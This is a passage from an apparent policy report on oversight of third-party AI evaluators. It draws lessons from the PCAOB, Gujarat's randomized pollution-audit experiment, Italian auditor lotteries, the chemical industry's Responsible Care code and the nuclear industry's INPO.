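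Andersen's collapse left four giant firms, which now audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market's value. The act didn't cause this concentration, but its rules can leave a large company with even fewer auditors to choose from. If one of the four audits the company, a second designs its financial systems and a third runs its internal audit, only the fourth is free to take over the audit at short notice.

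Large audit firms, like the EU's notified bodies, are so few that regulators find it hard to use the heaviest penalty. In 2004 the SEC barred Ernst & Young from taking on new public clients for six months, which hurt the firm but let existing clients keep their auditor. AI evaluation may need similar intermediate penalties.

The PCAOB has seldom used its full powers. POGO's *How an Agency You've Never Heard Of Is Leaving the Economy at Risk* found that in more than 16 years it had disciplined some of the biggest firms for only a tiny fraction of the apparent violations its staff identified. Under Erica Williams, who chaired it from January 2022 to July 2025, it imposed $83 million in penalties over audits. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* calculates that this was 76% of all such penalties in the board's history. The board therefore imposed about $24 million a year under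 Williams and a little over $1 million a year the rest of the time. The law had barely changed, so the difference came mainly from the people in charge.

### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's first administration proposed merging the PCAOB into the SEC, starting in 2022. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its duties to the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision.

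The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff substantially. The PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27% fewer than the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. By July 2026 the law firm King & Spalding was telling auditors that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

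The new leadership still supports inspection. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that inspectors had found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025. The board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants a permanent inspection programme for brokerage auditors by early 2027.

The PCAOB has its own staff and a levy reserved for inspecting auditors. If it merged into the SEC, inspections would have to compete with the agency's other work. Supporters of a merger can argue that the SEC already controls the PCAOB's rules, budget and membership, so a separate body mainly adds duplication. The levy protected the PCAOB from the audit firms, as Congress intended, but not from a government that wanted less regulation.

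### What an inspector of AI evaluators would need

Brundage and colleagues' proposed "auditor of auditors" for AI is modeled on the PCAOB. Above all, it would lack settled criteria. A PCAOB inspector can assess whether an auditor gathered enough evidence that a company's sales were real, because accounting rules define a sale and auditing standards describe how to check one. AI evaluation has no agreed answers to the equivalent questions. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 hacking tasks, runs each three times and concludes that the model is not dangerous. One inspector might find that sufficient, while another might want 500 tasks and a version of the model without safety training. The second inspector would have no agreed rule on which to base a fine.

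Accounting errors also tend to come to light. A company that invents its profits eventually runs out of cash or has to correct its accounts, and investigators can then re-examine the audit. A poor AI evaluation can go unnoticed indefinitely, so the inspector would have fewer known failures to learn from.

Inspectors also need records to review. A financial auditor has to record what it tested and why it reached its opinion, but an AI auditor in Illinois may not be allowed to keep copies of the evidence. The law could solve this by requiring the developer to store that evidence under seal for several years.

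Funding an AI inspector fairly would be harder. In 2001 the audit firms in the AICPA's section had about 17,000 public companies as clients, which provided a very broad base for a levy. If only the White House accord's six signatories paid for an AI inspector, each would cover a sixth of its budget on average and would have good reason to lobby for a smaller budget. A levy on the large businesses that buy AI services would spread the cost.

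An inspector could still start with questions that have clear answers. It could check whether an evaluator tested the version of the model named in its report, ran the tests it described, kept the results and disclosed any talks its staff had about taking other jobs. Most of these checks need only the evaluator's records and a few interviews. The inspector could wait to judge whether the tests were good enough until evaluators agree on what counts as good enough for at least one risk, such as cyberattacks.

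## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave American auditors a public inspector but left companies paying for their own audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists and the local pollution regulator ran an experiment in which a group of factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

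Gujarat's High Court set up the audit scheme in 1996. Factories that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a yearly report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board could fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity.

Gujarat already had the licensing, rotation and penalties that reformers want for AI auditors. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly. At that price, many auditors can't have taken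 all the measurements.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A lottery put 233 under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
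2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a pool of money raised for the study. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen.
4. **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

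The researchers also used the back-checks to measure how much the plants really polluted. The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same points in the plant and with the same methods. Near the end of the second year, they also checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning of the checks. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 plants from both groups.

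Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checkers were, so a plant could have run its filters only on audit day, making an honest auditor's readings look false. However, plants in both groups knew their audit dates, so this can't easily explain why auditors reported so differently under the two systems.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest sign of false reporting was in the readings for particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and under the old system 73% of auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit.

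The back-checkers found only 19% of readings in the range below the limit where the auditors' readings clustered. Honest auditors could have reported such a cluster if plants spent just enough on filters to stay legal, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet, but then the back-checkers would have found the cluster too. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, whereas the back-checks found that 59% did.

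The back-checkers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to protect clients would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring properly. Some auditors may therefore have filed false reports to save the cost of measuring rather than to favour a client.

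The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it:

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checkers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more violations at plants under the new system than at plants that hired them directly, so they evidently knew how to do an honest audit. The result therefore doesn't come from better auditors signing up for the new system.

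### Cleaner factories

Plants under the new system also polluted less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28% cut. (J-PAL is the four economists' research network.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

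Only the worst polluters cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the way the board punished plants, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

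In Gujarat, honest audits changed behaviour only where a regulator was likely to act on them. The White House accord on AI does not require anyone outside the company to act on an unfavourable report.

### Separating the parts

The experiment can't isolate the effect of who pays the auditor, although it is often cited as evidence on that question. Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. In terms of the first section's inequality, central payment and random assignment reduced the gain from leniency, and back-checks raised the chance of exposure.

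Two comparisons offer some clues. Reported pollution under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked also seemed to become more honest at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised someone might check them there too. The researchers did not randomise either comparison, so something else could explain the results.

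Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. And random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. The argument is convincing, and it suggests that changing only who pays the auditor would do much less than the headline result implies.

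A later study comes closer to testing the effect of assignment alone. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, examined the auditors who oversee the budgets of Italian towns. Mayors used to choose these auditors, but a 2011 reform required them to be drawn at random. The change took effect in each town when the current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so Vannutelli could compare towns that switched early with towns that had not yet switched.

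Before the reform, 57% of auditors were reappointed for a second term, and 7% had the same surname as a local politician. Both figures fell to 1%. Towns with randomly drawn auditors increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax, and these effects lasted for the auditor's three-year term. The effects were stronger in towns where the last auditor chosen by the mayor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed. This supports the idea that the prospect of future work makes auditors lenient.

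The Italian auditors also resemble embedded evaluators more than Gujarat's do, since they advise the town as well as check it, and they stay for years. But Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not whether the auditors' reports were true. The reform brought in thousands of new auditors, who account for much of the effect in small towns. The effects were also larger where auditors had more expertise, according to Vannutelli, so a lottery that ignored expertise could offset some of the benefit of independence. That is a serious concern in AI, where a specialist in biological weapons may know little about cyberattacks.

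### Whether the gains lasted

The experiment ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Gujarat kept at least part of the new system. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random across the state since March 2015, and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* also describes random assignment and a predetermined fee. J-PAL gives no details of back-checks or accuracy pay after 2015.

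India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, found problems with the later reports in its 2022 review of air pollution control in Gujarat. The review's *Other important issues* chapter covers 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019, on plants that included power stations and refineries. Only six of the reports assessed the plant's total emissions, and five of those got them wrong. Some readings didn't match the board's own inspections, and the public couldn't see the reports.

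A mismatch may mean that an auditor lied, or only that the two measurements were taken on different days. The national auditor didn't repeat the measurements, so its review can't show whether false reporting had returned. Another round of secret back-checks, like those near the end of the experiment, would settle the question at modest cost.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since adopted random assignment in national rules issued in August 2025. But the rules also let auditors take audits assigned by the company that runs the project, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid. If companies can still pick and pay their auditors directly, India will have kept the arrangement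 that failed in Gujarat.

### From chimneys to AI models

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second person could repeat a pollution reading. Parts of an AI evaluation can also be repeated. A back-checker could rerun the same hacking tasks on the same version of a model and check whether the score is the same. AI has an advantage here because a stored copy of a model doesn't change between visits, unlike factory smoke.

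Conclusions are much harder to back-check. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up depended heavily on the method, so a second team that got a different figure would not have shown that METR was dishonest or even wrong. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be risky for the same reason. It would reward them for guessing what the back-checker was likely to conclude, and an evaluator that noticed a danger everyone else had missed could lose money.

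AI evaluators would also be harder to check because there are so few AI evaluations. If each plant has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents readings at ten plants has an 89% chance of being back-checked at least once. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that does three evaluations a year would have about a 50% chance of avoiding back-checks all year. Regulators of AI evaluators would therefore have to repeat a much larger share of the work. They also couldn't look for suspicious clusters of scores just below a danger threshold until they had far more evaluations to compare.

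Random assignment would also need adjusting for AI, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model for any given risk, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms with similar skills. Even a lottery among three qualified groups would stop the developer from choosing the most lenient one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn about a client, which would suit AI evaluation.

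### A common fund for AI assessments

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund similar to Gujarat's central pool. Leading AI companies would pay into this AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Philanthropists could also contribute.

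An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. The fund would set entry requirements for assessors and approve methods. An assessor that worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel.

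Even at the low end, six companies would provide $60 million a year, ten times the cost of one $1 million audit for each. The fund could afford several competing evaluators and many back-checks. Back-checks were probably essential in Gujarat, though Koivula and Tlaie don't specifically propose them. Whoever runs the fund would also need to know which evaluators were qualified, and the proposed clearinghouse could help with that.

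Under the formula, a developer that rents its computing instead of building data centres may have little capital spending, and so would owe very little unless the fund also counted rent. A bigger problem is that contributions would be voluntary. In 2000, American audit firms refused to pay for reviews they disliked, and AI companies could do the same. A compulsory levy, like the one that finances the PCAOB, would be safer. Evaluators would also come to depend on one fund instead of one developer, so the fund should choose among qualified assessors by lottery wherever it can.

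The fund would do little to solve the problem of access. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors need sufficient access and suggest technical ways to protect company secrets, but their fund could not force a developer to grant that access. A developer could still offer a heavily filtered model for three days, or refuse to work with an evaluator that had embarrassed it.

Companies could promise to accept any assessor the fund sent, on published terms, and the fund could publicise refusals, but a law would be stronger. Illinois gives auditors a right to see the materials they need but lets the developer choose the auditor. Having an independent fund assign the auditor under such a law would fix the main weakness of each scheme. Even a legal requirement might not get every company audited. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, yet roughly 30% of the plants in the experiment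 submitted none in a given year. Some of these had closed or said they weren't eligible. The new system made no clear difference to the number of plants that submitted no audit.

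## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear power industries

Gujarat's regulator could order factories to accept a new audit system, whereas an association has only the power its members give it. After disasters badly damaged their reputations, the American chemical industry adopted a code called Responsible Care, and the American nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Companies in these industries make chemicals and electricity and don't test other companies' products, so they are a poor guide to how evaluators should work. This section uses them only as evidence on whether an association can discipline its own members.

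### A code without inspectors

In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in October 1989. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. Polls also showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered when other firms had accidents.

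The association made the code a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies. It contained over 100 management practices, but set no targets for results. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. (Michael Lenox is not the Clive Lennox who studied financial auditors.)

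Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. The association could expel members, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for failing to follow the code. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was part of the reason for this leniency, since it often limits the penalties that rival companies can agree to impose on each other.

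### Members against non-members

American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from a facility of its size and type. In 1990, 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care.

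Large and well-known companies, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad name, were more likely to be members. But so were companies that polluted more than others in their line of business.

Members then improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler of two comparisons, they improved significantly more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox accounted for lasting differences between companies. The second comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect in either direction.

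The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same years. If the association had published only its members' totals, Responsible Care would probably have looked like a great success. Lenox later told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry had cleaned up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

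King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Companies may also have joined because they were already finding it hard to cut pollution, in which case the programme wouldn't have caused their slow progress.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to solve this second problem in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. For each plant, they used the circumstances of the owner's other plants to predict whether the owner would join Responsible Care. For example, local political pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join, but shouldn't by itself change how much the owner's plant in Louisiana pollutes. If the Louisiana plant pollutes more or less than a similar plant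 whose owner didn't join, membership is a plausible cause.

They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three and a half years of progress at a typical plant.

The method fails if a company's plants affect each other. If the owner moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana to escape the pressure, pollution in Louisiana would rise for a reason unrelated to Responsible Care. The size of the estimate is also uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no average change in pollution per employee, though some of its tests showed a smaller increase. Neither version found that membership made the average plant cleaner.

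The programme may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership improved safety. This is possibly because an explosion harms the company's own staff and equipment and makes the news, so managers already want to prevent it and will use good advice. Steady pollution within legal limits costs the company much less.

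### Why poor performers join

Adverse selection occurs when an association attracts the members it least wants because outsiders can't tell them from the others. A company with a bad record gains more from a respectable label than one with a good record, and if nobody checks, it can get the label by doing little more than the paperwork.

This can ruin an association. Suppose membership is worth $1 million a year in goodwill when every member follows the code, and proportionately less when some don't. Following the code costs $400,000 a year, and pretending to follow it costs $50,000.

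| Sincere members | Pretenders | Value of membership | Gain to a sincere member | Gain to a pretender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | – |
| 20 | 10 | $667,000 | $267,000 | $617,000 |
| 20 | 40 | $333,000 | –$67,000 | $283,000 |

With 40 pretenders, the sincere members would do better to leave, and once they left, the label would be worthless. An inspection would prevent this if it had a 50% chance of exposing a pretender and exposure cost the pretender $2 million. The expected loss would be $1 million, more than the maximum gain of $950,000 from pretending.

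Responsible Care did not collapse in this way. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving or that dirty ones were rushing to join after 1990. Very large companies may have stayed because they would bear so much of the damage from a bad industry reputation. Some dirty companies may also have joined for the better reason that they had the most to learn from the others.

Even a company that joins sincerely may make less effort afterwards, which economists call moral hazard. King and Lenox describe membership as a kind of insurance, because a company can cite the code after an accident as evidence that it took care. This could explain why members' plants polluted more, although neither pollution study tested it directly.

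An AI evaluator could use a standard such as AEF-1 in the same way. A careless evaluator that filled in the checklist would look much like METR to anyone who didn't read its report closely.

### Outside certification

The association changed the programme after these criticisms. According to its reply in the Duke Chronicle, by October 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders had to verify. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that from 2005 the association required every participant to obtain independent certification. The trade journalist Nick Basta called the move to compulsory compliance and auditing "remarkable", even if the programme had begun as a way to prevent regulation.

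The data in both studies of pollution end before the change, so they are evidence against letting members assess themselves but don't show that certification solved the problem. King is optimistic. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and cites a government report that credited his work with Lenox with helping Responsible Care to achieve its promise. Because the report concerns his own influence, he is not a neutral judge of that claim.

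Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some economists consider voluntary pollution programmes quite effective, while others argue "with equal conviction" that they are useless or harmful. Certification may have changed little, because a plant with good routines could probably pass without reducing its emissions.

### How INPO inspects a nuclear plant

The nuclear industry chose inspection almost from the start of its self-regulation. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter government rules, and the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

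INPO's position looks unpromising on paper because the companies it inspects fund it and their chief executives make up most of its board. The best outside description of its work comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), which considered whether oil companies should copy the INPO model.

At the time, INPO sent about 20 people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were utility employees who joined for that inspection only and could not work for the utility being inspected. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site, where it watched operators deal with simulated emergencies. It took another week or two to write up its findings and review them with INPO's president.

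INPO has since made its inspections more flexible. Visits by full teams of 18 to 25 people now alternate with visits by smaller teams, whose size depends on how well the plant has been doing, according to INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Between visits, INPO's staff monitor data from every plant.

INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors then running. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it avoided the shortage of expertise that often weakens government inspectors.

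### Grades, insurance and the regulator

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president meets the utilities' chief executives, of whom there were 26 in 2011, in a private room and shows them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

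Responsible Care also relied on shame in front of one's peers, but INPO's chief executives saw grades from an inspection rather than each other's self-assessments.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual company through which plant owners insure their property, also charges less for plants with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would replace INPO's oversight, and might lose its cover. No utility had tried this by 2011. A utility that stopped supporting INPO would put its own insurance at risk, whereas American audit firms in 2000 could withhold money from the body that supervised them.

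The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, backs INPO's self-regulation with its own inspections and the power to shut plants down. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules and hasn't reported it, INPO's policy is to make sure the NRC finds out.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how INPO and the NRC could work together. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, arranged meetings and inspected again, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't do enough. The NRC then ordered the plant shut down. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

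The National Commission treats the case as the moment when INPO won respect. But the case may also show the limits of INPO's power, since the executives didn't leave until 1988, more than three years after the first reports, and INPO could not have closed the plant itself.

The political scientist Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the best-known explanation of why utilities put up with such treatment. After Three Mile Island, their leaders believed that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all, so each had a strong interest in how the others ran their reactors. Rees considered INPO a surprising success, but he also thought it needed the NRC, which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" in a later work that King and Lenox cite.

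### Whether INPO made plants safer

American nuclear plants became safer. The National Commission reports that automatic emergency shutdowns became much less common and that the rate of what it calls collective radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. It concludes that INPO "does appear" to have helped.

INPO's contribution to improvements in nuclear safety is very hard to measure because every American nuclear utility belongs to it, leaving researchers no non-members for comparison. Responsible Care could be tested because most chemical companies never joined. Universal membership does prevent adverse selection, since good and bad operators alike are members.

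The regulator was changing too. After the accident the NRC set up a task force to revise its basic safety policy, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more regulation and tougher enforcement. Even NEI, the industry's lobby group, credits the regulator as well as the industry in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), which lists the utilities' safety culture, a strong NRC, INPO and the NRC's focus on the largest risks.

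Commercial incentives probably contributed too. About half of the country's reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power companies when states opened their electricity markets to competition. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety improved after the sales. INPO inspected both groups, so it can't explain the difference. The result casts some doubt on King and Lenox's suggestion that INPO worked partly because utilities faced little competition.

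INPO keeps its grades confidential so that staff will speak frankly to its inspectors. This is a good reason, but the secrecy prevents the public from checking whether plants with a 1 have fewer accidents. In 2011 roughly 85% to 90% of plants had a 1 or a 2, and INPO had given nobody a 5 since the late 1980s. This could mean that the plants were excellent or that the grading was generous. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that both INPO and the NRC inspected some plants too gently, and that INPO has a conflict of interest because the industry funds it.

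INPO could answer some of this without exposing anyone's current performance. It could let independent researchers compare its grades from the 1990s with the safety events that plants later reported to the NRC. If low grades didn't predict these events, the private meeting of chief executives would look much less impressive.

### Four conditions

King and Lenox concluded from the two cases that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and don't compete with it. Their argument and Rees's suggest four conditions:

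| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | The public blamed the whole industry for one company's accident | Executives feared that one accident could ruin every utility |
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Teams that include staff of other utilities visit every plant |
| A costly sanction | Expulsion, which the association had not used | Low grades shown to other chief executives, dearer insurance and possible suspension |
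| A public authority able to step in | No public body enforced the code | The NRC can shut a plant, and INPO must see that violations reach it |

Both industries had a shared reputation to protect, so this condition is a better explanation for why they founded the programmes than for why one was stricter. The other three conditions differ more clearly between the industries. But two cases can't prove that all three are necessary, especially as INPO also dealt with far fewer companies and, unlike the chemical association, did no lobbying.

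AI evaluators partly meet the first condition. Clients struggle to tell good evaluators from bad ones, so a scandal at one would probably damage the others. The AI Evaluator Forum, with twelve members, is also small enough for its leaders to know each other's work. But a poor evaluation is much easier to hide than a nuclear accident, so evaluators have much less reason than nuclear utilities to worry about each other's mistakes.

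They don't meet the second, because evaluators complete the AEF-1 checklist themselves, as chemical companies once did with their progress reports. The forum doesn't have the resources to copy INPO's inspections in full. An inspection by twenty people over five weeks takes 100 person-weeks, nearly four times the labor METR put into its whole October assessment of Anthropic. The forum could start by having two people from other members review the records of one finished evaluation for a week. Developers would have to agree to this in their contracts, because much of the evidence belongs to them.

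The third condition is also missing, since AEF-1 has no equivalent of INPO's link to insurance. CREST had more power over penetration testers because the government required its certificates for some work. Insurers or large buyers of AI could give the forum similar power by relying only on evaluators that had passed a peer inspection.

Whether evaluators meet the fourth condition depends on where they work. The EU comes closest, because of the AI Office's planned scores and the Commission's power to appoint its own experts. Neither the Illinois act nor the White House accord assigns a public body to check auditors' work.

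An authority also has to use its powers. The National Commission describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating coal ash and left power companies to follow a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. The NRC has had lapses too. The watchdog group POGO complained that the NRC had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that plant operators said they had made.

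The forum could adopt one of INPO's rules without waiting for new laws. If the forum learned that a member had hidden a financial interest in a developer the member was auditing under the Illinois act, it could tell the member to report the matter, and inform the attorney general itself if the member refused.
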